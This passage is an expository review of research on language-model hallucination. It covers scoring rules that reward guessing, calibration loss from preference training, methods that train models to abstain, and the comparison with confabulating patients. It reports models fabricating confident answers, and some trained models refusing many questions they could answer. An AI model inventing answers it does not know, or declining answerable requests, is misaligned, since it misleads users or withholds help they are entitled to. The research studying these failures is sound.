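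The researchers tested whether the models had detected the flaws by interrupting their reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. When interrupted, the models could correctly reply "I don't know" in more than half of the cases where they would otherwise have run out of tokens, and in a smaller but notable share of the cases where they would otherwise have invented an answer. When asked why a problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but that question reveals that the problem is flawed, and explaining a flaw is easier than detecting one. Probes provided better evidence, since by the end of the reasoning they could usually tell flawed problems from sound ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

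The word "knowingly" in the title is still too strong. When interrupted, models produced "I don't know" less often and with less confidence in cases where they later failed to decline than in cases where they declined. The signal was therefore weaker in the failures, as well as less effective.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the signal's effect. Whenever a probe indicated that a problem was probably flawed, they inserted a reminder that the problem might lack information and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it did. The table shows the results for 284 flawed and 284 sound problems.

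| Model | Flawed problems declined, % | With reminder, % | Sound problems solved, % | With reminder, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 17 | 61 | 62 | 61 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21 | 74 | 70 | 67 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37 | 74 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47 | 75 | 61 | 62 |
| Qwen3 14B | 54 | 78 | 67 | 65 |

After the reminder, which did not mention what was missing, the models correctly explained the flaw in 53 to 69 per cent of the flawed problems, up from 14 to 48 per cent. They could therefore find many more flaws than they had first reported. But some may have found the flaw only when the reminder made them check again, in which case they had not ignored a flaw they had already detected.

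### Ignored signals and wrong signals

Some of these false answers came despite a correct signal, and others came from a wrong one. The reasoning models that could say "I don't know" when interrupted, but later invented an answer, had a correct signal that did not determine their final answer. Ferrando and colleagues found another example in an older Gemma chat model. They tested a feature that also responds to text about unknown or undisclosed information. Among the questions the model answered rather than declined, this feature predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.73, so some signal of the errors was present even though the model answered.

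The model answered the question about Karpathy because its signal was wrong. The "known answer" features were active although it did not know of any paper he had written, and they suppressed the features that would have led it to decline. Making the model follow this signal more strictly would not have helped, but there may have been a better signal elsewhere in the model. For example, if it had named a different paper each time someone asked, semantic entropy would have shown that it was guessing. Anthropic's researchers do not describe such a test.

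A wrong signal can also make a model underestimate what it knows. Another report on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a Claude Haiku model that was told to play a child. The role strengthened the activity behind "I don't know", even though the model knew the answer.

Better detection of missing information cannot fix every failure. Kamiński and colleagues made models ask a clarifying question whenever a probe indicated that a user had not yet given enough information. This did not reliably improve the final results. Even when the researchers replaced the probe with the true labels, the success rate was no more than 8 percentage points higher. The models' main remaining difficulty was using the user's clarification.

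### Why guessing pays on most tests

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that false answers persist because most tests reward guessing. The usual test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of gaining a point and loses nothing by being wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than for a fairly good answer containing false statements.

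Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* with each question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. The best report criterion is again the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With a gain of 1 and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*), it is

(*t*/(1 − *t*)) / (1 + *t*/(1 − *t*)) = *t*.

The fraction simplifies to *t* because 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*) equals 1/(1 − *t*). Answering therefore pays only when confidence exceeds *t*.

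When *t* is 0, a wrong answer has no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. When *t* is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5/0.5, or one point, and an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong. When *t* is 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or nine points, and an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above 90 per cent. The table shows the expected score for three levels of confidence.

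| Chance of being right | *t* = 0, no penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty of 1 | *t* = 0.9, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model with 70 per cent confidence should therefore answer under the first two rules and decline under the third. A rule that gives a fraction *t* of a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. If declining earns 0.75 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident.

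OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

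The incentive also discourages developers from adopting known remedies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would therefore reject the version that made fewer errors.

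### What models learn from text

Grading can explain only why false answers survive later training. They originate in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. People sometimes write down a birthday they know, but they rarely write that they don't know one. A model trained on such text learns that a birthday usually follows the words "was born on". The Claude model's reply about pickleball, which it gave outside the chat format, is a guess of this kind.

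More training of this kind does not necessarily make a model express doubt more often. Chen and colleagues tested their Classical Chinese model at seven points during its training. The ratio of its perplexity on invented history to its perplexity on real history rose from 1.21 to 1.50, but the rate at which it expressed doubt about unfamiliar questions stayed between about 2 and 8 per cent, with no upward trend.

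Adding more admissions of ignorance to the text would not solve the problem completely. Kalai and colleagues prove that even error-free text containing many such admissions leads to false answers. They compare producing a valid answer with the task of judging whether a proposed answer is valid. In their test of this task, half of the proposed answers are valid and half are random errors. The two error rates are related by

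false answers ≥ 2 × misjudged answers − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

*V* is the largest number of valid replies to any question, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often texts occur. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If it is small, a model that misjudges 20 per cent of proposed birthdays will give a false one at least about 39 per cent of the time.

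The proof also gives a rough minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20 per cent of questions about birthdays. Two of the same researchers reached a similar result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but that analysis did not include questions or abstentions.

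These limits apply only to models whose probabilities match the text. A model that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise declines would never give a false answer, but it would be poor at predicting text. Later training can make a model more like this, and chat training taught Claude to decline the question about Batkin.

### Training on human preferences

Later training can also make models more willing to guess. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce replies that this second model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that if the scores favour confidence and length over accuracy, the language model will shift towards detailed fabrications. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues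 found that the preference data used to train models were biased against hedged text.

The best-known evidence that this stage damages calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did.

More recent work mostly agrees. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning and preference training harm calibration even when accuracy improves. It also cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one explanation, preference collapse, in which training concentrates probability on the kind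 of reply people prefer and leaves less for alternatives that might be right. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to a question's wording than the base version was.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even when it doesn't use human preferences. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studied training that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Models became more confident and more overconfident during this training. But they were already badly calibrated before it, with calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics, so reinforcement learning did not cause all of the problem.

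Further training can reverse the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning and were then trained to imitate correct answers, including solutions the models had written themselves. Their calibration error was 0.034 and their AUROC 0.879, compared with 0.135 and 0.809 when they were given more reinforcement learning instead.

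A model can be poorly calibrated and still have the signal, as GPT-4o's high AUROC illustrates. The AUROCs for Qwen3 are more worrying because they suggest that the kind of training can affect the signal itself.

### Objections to the incentive account

Developers run most benchmarks after training, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores still shape models, because developers use the scores to choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody has changed the scoring of the main leaderboards and observed whether the next models guess less.

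Models also differ more than a shared incentive would suggest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 compete on many of the same tests, yet Carbon had a far lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Some developers may resist the incentive, or other tests may offset it, so the account could still be right. But the incentive alone cannot predict how a particular model will behave.

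Models also often guess even when the instructions discourage it. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. If models simply adjusted their guessing to the stakes, this instruction should have stopped it. Training on tests without penalties may have made guessing a habit that a single instruction does not override. Newer models may adjust better. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA because it often declined to answer, but it was more accurate than o4-mini when the researchers stated the scoring rules in the question.

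Kalai and colleagues argue, against some critics, that neither greater accuracy nor special tests for false answers will solve the problem. They say that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as a birthday that nobody has published, and that a few special tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. The first point is right in principle, but greater accuracy still helps a great deal, as the fall in wrong answers between Claude Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2 shows.

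The most important limit of the account is that it does not explain why a model would have high confidence in a false answer, only why its report criterion might be too low. With a penalty of nine points, a model should withhold an answer that it gives a 70 per cent chance of being right. But if recognising Karpathy's name leads the model to give a wrong title a 95 per cent chance of being right, the same penalty will not stop it from answering.

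## Can models be taught to act on the signal?

Models can learn to decline many questions that they would otherwise answer wrongly, and much of the information they need for this is present before this training. However, trained models often also withhold many right answers. On new subjects, a trained model's confidence often still ranks its answers fairly well by how likely they are to be right, but the model may decline far too many questions or far too few.

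Training can also test whether a model already had the signal. If researchers teach a model to abstain by showing it which of its answers were wrong, success is little evidence that it did, because the model may have learned from the corrections. The treatment of confabulating patients is ambiguous for the same reason. But if researchers train the model using only its own confidence, and it then makes fewer errors on new questions, the information that separates right answers from wrong ones must have come from the model.

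### Training on the model's own confidence

Asaria and colleagues ran this test on their six Llama and Qwen3 models, using answer probability as the measure of confidence. They chose a cut-off and replaced each answer below it with "I'm not sure." They kept the answers above the cut-off, even the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned each model on these replies and tested it on 700 new questions. No person or thing appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model could not succeed by remembering which names to decline.

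For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model the same way, but used the correct answers to decide which replies to replace. They set the confidence cut-off so that both copies would answer about the same number of questions.

| Model | Original: wrong, % of answers | Trained on correct answers: wrong, % of answers | Trained on own confidence: wrong, % of answers | Trained on own confidence: right answers kept, % |
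|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71 | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59 | 21 | 17 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 15 | 16 | 57 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66 | 22 | 19 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58 | 21 | 18 | 37 |

The last column compares the number of right answers before and after training. Its values follow from the published rates if the original models answered every question.

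Knowing the correct answers gave no detectable advantage for any of the six models. The test could have missed a modest advantage, because Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 test questions after training and the researchers trained each version only once.

For Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers fell from 44.5 to about 6 per cent of all questions, while right answers fell from 55.5 to about 32 per cent. The model lost one right answer for every 1.6 errors it avoided. Asaria and colleagues report roughly seven errors avoided for each right answer lost, but their results imply at most four for any model. Qwen3 1.7B reached four, but it was wrong so often that declining at random would have avoided three errors for each right answer lost.

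The correctness-trained copies followed an older method. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) compared a model's answers with the correct ones and trained it to add "I am sure" when they matched and "I am unsure" when they didn't. In another version, they asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the least consistent answers as unsure. This version was better than the original at ranking right answers above wrong ones in eight of 12 comparisons. It is a less clean test than the later study because the training text still contained the correct answers.

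### Rewarding calibrated confidence

With reinforcement learning, researchers can reward a model for stating an appropriate confidence as well as for being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it and state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward was

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

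If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. That reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which rises with *p*. The model therefore does best if it picks the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

Not every penalty for inaccurate confidence has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, even if the model stated its confidence correctly. The model would do better to give a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

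Damani's group trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They also trained a copy with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and tested both models on six other question sets.

| Model and measure of confidence | AUROC, training task | Calibration error, training task | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
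|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although the probabilities of its answer tokens did. With the calibration reward, stated confidence ranked answers about as well as those probabilities did and had a far smaller calibration error. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 62.1 per cent compared with 63.0. On this task, the reward seems mainly to have taught the model to report information that was already available.

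On the other sets of questions, the trained confidence was clearly better than answer probability. Part of this advantage came from reasoning about uncertainty before stating a number. Without that step, the calibration error on these sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26.

When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, answer probability barely predicted whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.52. A likely reason is that the model settles on an answer while reasoning and then copies it out, so the final tokens are probable whether or not the answer is right. But a probe of the same model's internal activity reached 0.65, close to the 0.67 of the confidence trained with the calibration reward, so some of the signal was evidently still inside the model.

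### Rewarding abstention

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, rewarded a model for knowing whether its other answers would agree. The model answered each question ten times, adding "sure" or "unsure" each time, and a program grouped the answers by meaning. The confidence reward for an answer was

*R* = 1 if its group had at least five members and the model was "sure", or if its group had fewer than five and the model was "unsure"; otherwise *R* = 0.

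If seven of ten answers are "Paris", those seven are rewarded for adding "sure" and the other three for adding "unsure", whichever city is correct. Without a separate reward for right answers, this rule led the model to abstain on almost every question, because inconsistent wrong answers marked "unsure" earned the full confidence reward and a right answer could earn no more. An and Xu therefore added a reward for right answers, so their final method cannot show that the model's own signal was enough.

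Models can also learn to abstain too often when the reward depends directly on being right. Arora and colleagues gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and *c* for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", so the best report criterion is a probability of success equal to *c*. In practice, standard reinforcement learning was unstable. In one maze, a small neural network could head for the goal or for a safe square that was easier to reach. When *c* was 0.3 or more, it always went to the safe square.

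The reward was sensible, but the learning process got stuck. A model that nearly always declines rarely succeeds, so it gets few examples of success to learn from, and the updates that could change its behaviour shrink towards zero. Arora's group instead had the model maximise

(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log(1 − *P*(error)).

The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a model that always declines still gets a strong push to attempt problems.

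The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent of attempts and correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. The model avoided more than 20 errors for each correct answer it lost, compared with 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions.

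Abstention may work better in mathematics because a long solution gives the model many chances to detect a problem, while a short factual answer gives it none. Before declining to answer, the trained model wrote, for example, that it could not recall a technique or that it had found a discrepancy in its derivation. But a program checked the answers throughout training, so the result does not show how well the model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones before training.

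Caution can even increase success when mistakes are irreversible. In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 reduced the share of games lost from 17 to 6 per cent and raised the share completed from 67 to 77 per cent. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves led to positions from which the model could still finish the game.

### Learning when the evidence is enough

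An untrained model often becomes more confident as it gets more evidence, whether or not the evidence settles the question. To correct this, Li and colleagues made versions of each case with different evidence removed, had a model answer each version ten times, and recorded how many answers were right. They then trained a copy of the model so that its probability of answering a version, instead of seeking more information, matched the success rate for that version.

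One case was a two-day-old boy with green vomit and a swollen abdomen. He had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Given only his history, Qwen3.5-9B got the diagnosis right in two of ten attempts. Its confidence was 0.96 before training and 0.50 afterwards. Adding an X-ray that suggested a blockage raised its success rate to 40%, but its confidence after training was still only 0.51. With the biopsy that confirmed the disease added as well, the model was right every time and its confidence after training was 0.97.

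Training also improved the ranking of cases by confidence. For Kimi K2.6, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84 on hospital cases and from 0.75 to 0.79 on multi-step questions. Rescaling the model's pre-training-run confidence, much as temperature scaling does, left the AUROC unchanged. The model's choice between answering and seeking evidence therefore carried information after training that it had not carried before.

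### Using the signal without training

Researchers can also detect doubt by asking the same question with and without "I don't know" as an option. In the experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, small models rarely chose that option, but adding it often made them switch between the other answers. The researchers therefore counted any change of answer as an abstention. This reduced wrong answers from 40.3 to 20.1 per cent of all questions but also withheld right answers on 9.3 per cent, so the method avoided about two errors for each right answer it lost.

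Asking the models to check their own answers reduced errors only to 32.6 per cent. The models' answers were thus less stable when wrong, even though the models seldom expressed doubt. Checking for changes suits weak models best. It brought no overall benefit when Qwen3-4B already got about 85 per cent of a set of common-sense questions right.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option can make models abstain on problems they are able to solve. In those cases, models choose the option because of the prompt, not because they lack knowledge.

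Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had 11 models list the information they needed to answer a question and rate their confidence in each item. A model answered only if its average confidence was at least 0.90. Of the 817 multiple-choice questions based on popular misconceptions, the models answered 8.9 per cent wrongly with this method and 13.1 per cent wrongly with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

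Right answers, however, fell from 86.9 to about 78.6 per cent. The models lost two right answers for each error they avoided, so the method is worthwhile only if an error does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Declining at random would have lost nearly seven right answers for each error avoided. The models' ratings were therefore informative, but when a model is usually right, even a fairly good signal will block more right answers than wrong ones.

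### Does training reveal the signal or create it?

The six models trained by Asaria's group learned more than a habit of refusing. The share of their answers that were wrong fell sharply in all six, whereas declining at random would have left it unchanged.

An experiment with a single training example gives more direct evidence that models can already recognise missing information. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a reasoning model acted as its own teacher and practised on one problem that lacked a necessary rate. It then abstained more often on other unanswerable problems. When the researchers restored the missing sentence and changed nothing else, training on the problem no longer had this effect. One problem cannot teach a model much about recognising missing information, so the model could probably do so already. Short examples without numbers or mathematical terms also increased abstention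 in mathematics and science. But the experiment concerns information missing from a question, so it does not show that models can be trained as easily to abstain when they lack the knowledge to answer.

Another possibility is that models learn which topics to avoid. Asaria and colleagues tested their models on new names, but the models could still have learned to decline questions about obscure ones. This rule would work well, since Llama 3.1 8B's error rate ranged from 32 to 89 per cent depending on how popular the subject was. It would be a crude version of the way people use familiarity to judge what they know. It would also explain why the models declined so many questions they would have answered correctly.

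Comparing models can show how much of a trained signal is specific to each one. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether each would answer correctly. The two models predicted Qwen's success about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. Similarly, Li's group found that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, trained on Kimi K2.6's success rates, predicted Kimi's success about as well as Kimi itself did. Training on correctness can evidently teach a model which questions are hard without improving its access to its own knowledge.

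Asaria and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on another model's confidence abstains as well as one trained on its own. If it did, a model's own confidence would still be informative, but mostly about the questions.

A trained model can also look better at judging its answers when it has only become better at answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing methods that answer the same number of questions. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method declines 30 questions, including 20 of the errors. That leaves 20 errors among 70 answers. A trained version that declines the same 30 questions but corrects five of the other errors leaves only 15, although it is no better at judging when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues found that their training made answers more accurate, so a better signal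 may explain only part of their results.

### Transfer to new subjects

If a model learns only about its training questions, the improvement should disappear on a new subject. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam cases and tested it on hospital cases. Its AUROC on hospital cases was 0.69 before training, 0.75 after training on exam cases and 0.82 after training on hospital cases. When the two sets were swapped, the figures were 0.75, 0.78 and 0.82. A little under half of the improvement carried over each way, so the model learned something general as well as something specific to each set. However, the model trained on exam cases gave less accurate confidence values on hospital cases than the untrained model did, even though it ranked the cases better.

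R-Tuning shows how much harm such a mismatch can do. An and Xu used it to train Llama 3 8B on one set of factual questions, then scored the model from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the questions it could answer and declined the rest. It scored 79 on similar questions, but 50 on general trivia and 40 on science exam questions. The model answered 65 per cent of the science questions correctly before training and 15 per cent afterwards. Judging by the other published scores, this was mostly because it declined questions it could answer. Their own method, which rewarded agreement and right answers, transferred better, scoring 74 on the training task, 71 on trivia and 62 on science.

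Zhang and colleagues reported that the ability to decline generalised to new tasks. They mostly measured how well the model's confidence ranked its answers, while An and Xu's score depends on which questions the model declines. The two findings are compatible if a model's confidence still ranks its answers usefully on a new subject but the model applies the wrong report criterion.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers attached a small trained component to a model and tested it on sets of questions it had not been trained on. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one version declined 91 per cent of the answerable questions in a new set, and another declined only 8 per cent of the questions that lacked enough information to answer. With 7 billion parameters, the abstention score separated answerable from unanswerable questions in a new set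 with an AUROC of 0.93, but the rule for deciding when to abstain transferred poorly. In one test, the trained version did slightly worse than the original model did when choosing from three options.

A criterion that users can adjust might reduce this problem. On AbstentionBench, Arora and colleagues' mathematics-trained model had an average F1 score for abstention of 0.47 with a fairly bold instruction and 0.68 with the most cautious one. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.59. The instruction clearly affected behaviour outside mathematics, but the F1 score alone does not show how selectively the model abstained, because a model that declines every question can also score fairly high.

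Evidence is scarcest for questions without a checkable answer. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) notes that the recent studies that reward abstention rely on tasks where a program can verify the answer or where a premise is objectively missing. Users also ask for judgements that no program can mark, and a reward based on right and wrong answers cannot teach a model when to decline to give them.

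## How far does the comparison between patients and models hold?

Confabulating patients and language models both give fluent false answers without meaning to deceive anyone, and both decline some kinds of question far more readily than others. But patients make these errors because an injury has damaged checks they used to have, while models answer too readily because of how their developers trained them. Most published comparisons rely on argument rather than experiments, and the few experiments have tested healthy people instead of patients.

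### Hirstein's account of confabulation

In *Introduction: What is confabulation?*, the philosopher Hirstein (2009) argues that confabulating patients do not realize that they do not know because they have two kinds of damage. Damage to memory or perception leaves them without some piece of information, and further damage disables the processes that check and correct what memory and perception supply. People with only the first kind of damage notice the problem and admit it. For example, many patients whose injury affects only the hippocampus or other parts of the temporal lobes freely say that they cannot remember.

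Hirstein applies this account to more than memory. Some blind patients insist that they can see. Another example is split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. If such a patient holds a key in the left hand with eyes closed, the right hemisphere can identify it, but the left hemisphere, which controls speech, has no information about it. The patient confidently names something else, such as a pen.

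By Hirstein's definition, people confabulate when they confidently make an ill-grounded claim that they believe, and they do not know it is ill-grounded but should. A confabulation can therefore be true. A patient who has named the wrong day four times and then says "Tuesday" on a Tuesday may still be confabulating.

Hirstein's account explains why amnesia alone does not cause confabulation, but he exaggerates when he writes of patients' "stunning lack of willingness" to admit ignorance. Most of them decline to answer impossible questions. He also treats checking as a single safeguard, although Hebscher's former confabulators were poor at judging their answers and still withheld them appropriately. According to Metapsychology's review of Hirstein's 2005 book, *Brain Fiction*, the theory has one stage too many, because some confabulations are quite plausible and so nothing need be wrong with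 the process that produces them. Bortolotti and Cox (2009) also argue, in *'Faultless' ignorance*, that definitions of this kind do not give sufficient conditions for confabulation.

Confabulating patients often have weak signs of bodily arousal, including less of the slight sweating that accompanies emotion. Hirstein suggests that people may need a bodily feeling of uncertainty before they attend to a doubt and revise what they believe. If so, a patient could have a warning signal, in the form of a doubt, that never affects the reply, but nobody has shown that this happens.

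### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"?

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, propose calling models' false statements confabulations rather than hallucinations. A hallucination is a sensory experience of something that is not there, and models have no sensory experiences. They argue that confabulation means producing false details without recognising them as false, and does not imply consciousness. Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, report another reason for the change, that "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental disorders.

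Several writers had made similar proposals earlier in 2023. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (Beren, 2023) compares models with amnesic and split-brain patients. According to Beren, models cannot say they don't know a fact because their training text would have continued with the fact itself. Kalai and colleagues later developed a similar explanation in detail. The journalist Benj Edwards preferred the term "confabulation" because ChatGPT, like a patient's brain, fills gaps creatively. But patients' answers to impossible questions support gap-filling less than they support any other explanation of confabulation.

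Smith and colleagues also compare a model to a left hemisphere working without the right one. This fits some patients with right-sided strokes, but the research on false memories points more to the orbitofrontal cortex and the vmPFC than to one side of the brain. Smith and colleagues attribute models' false details to randomness in the models' output, but randomness cannot explain the wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

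Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, accept "confabulation" as a general term but also want more specific ones. One is source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from. They asked a small Llama 2 model to describe detritivores, animals that eat dead matter, and it gave a short description. When they asked for a citation, it invented a paper and summarised it. A person with source amnesia once learned the fact from a particular source, whereas a model may have combined thousands of texts.

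Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject both words. In their view, a metaphor helps only if its source is clear and resembles the thing it describes. Researchers define confabulation in different ways, so it is not a clear source. Limiting it to false memories of personal events would make it clearer, but chatbots have no such events to remember. Pantsar and Fabry also argue that confabulation helps people make sense of themselves, and that nothing suggests it does this for chatbots.

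Their objection is strongest for false memories of the patient's own life. It is weaker for the patients who accepted false statements about Noah's Ark, because a model can make the same mistake. A purpose such as making sense of oneself may explain why Henry said his children were adopted, but it does not explain why "4 months" came to mind.

*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, recommends a third word, "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech that is indifferent to truth. Pantsar and Fabry reject it because a chatbot has no agenda to be indifferent about. The choice still matters because each word suggests a different failure. A bullshitter may have doubts that don't affect what he says, as when a signal of doubt goes unused, whereas a confabulator, in Hirstein's sense, does not know that anything is wrong.

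AI researchers have not settled on a meaning for "confabulation" either. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for arbitrary wrong answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for almost the opposite, an error that persists under any change short of retraining the model. If the model can answer an equivalent question correctly, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion instead. Sui and colleagues cite a third definition, a mismatch between a model's output and a probe's result on whether that output is true. That definition requires an internal signal of the error, whereas Hirstein's requires the speaker not to know that the claim is ill-grounded.

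*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) makes the boldest comparison, calling the parallel between Korsakoff patients and language models "not metaphorical" but "formal". It attributes patients' confabulation to hippocampal damage, although patients with only that damage usually admit that they cannot remember. It also claims that neither patients nor models can distinguish their fabrications from legitimate answers without outside help. This is not true of models in general, since the models in Kadavath's study could often identify which of their own answers were false.

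### Experiments with people and models

Two short papers published through the University of Vienna describe work towards a direct comparison, but neither reports one. The first, *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025), proposes a task for healthy people and models. It builds on a well-known experiment in which people study a list of related words and then remember a related word that was not on it. The new task would use ambiguous or misleading cues to test long-term memory. The researchers would record people's accuracy, reaction times and mental effort, and give models parallel tasks. They expect models to confabulate more when prompts are vague. The paper describes only a plan and reports no participants or results.

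The second paper has results, but only for a model. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar collected 608 replies from Llama 3.1 8B, and three cognitive science students judged 359 of them (59 per cent) to be confabulations. The researchers had designed the prompts to elicit confabulations, so this figure doesn't show how often the model confabulates in ordinary use.

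The students' judgements also differed considerably. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, one student's judgements scored 0.61 and the average of all three scored 0.82. The study was small, with one model and three student judges, and the students did not do the task themselves, so it cannot show whether people and models make similar errors.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) did test both people and models in a larger study, *Who Detects Better?* They wrote 346 questions containing errors, such as mistakes of common sense or logic, and tested 251 people and five models, including GPT-4o. The models generally detected the errors more accurately. Detecting such errors is closer to judging the statement about Moses than to recalling a fact, so a model that does it better than people could still be worse than they are at recognising that it does not know an answer.

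Studies comparing confidence in people and language models have produced mixed results. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of this research, some commercial models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better than people did on certain tasks, such as predicting American football results, but those experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. One of these studies, by Cash and colleagues, also found that models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, had difficulty adjusting their confidence to reflect their past performance. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that people and models can seem closely aligned but differ in many ways.

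### What patients and models have in common

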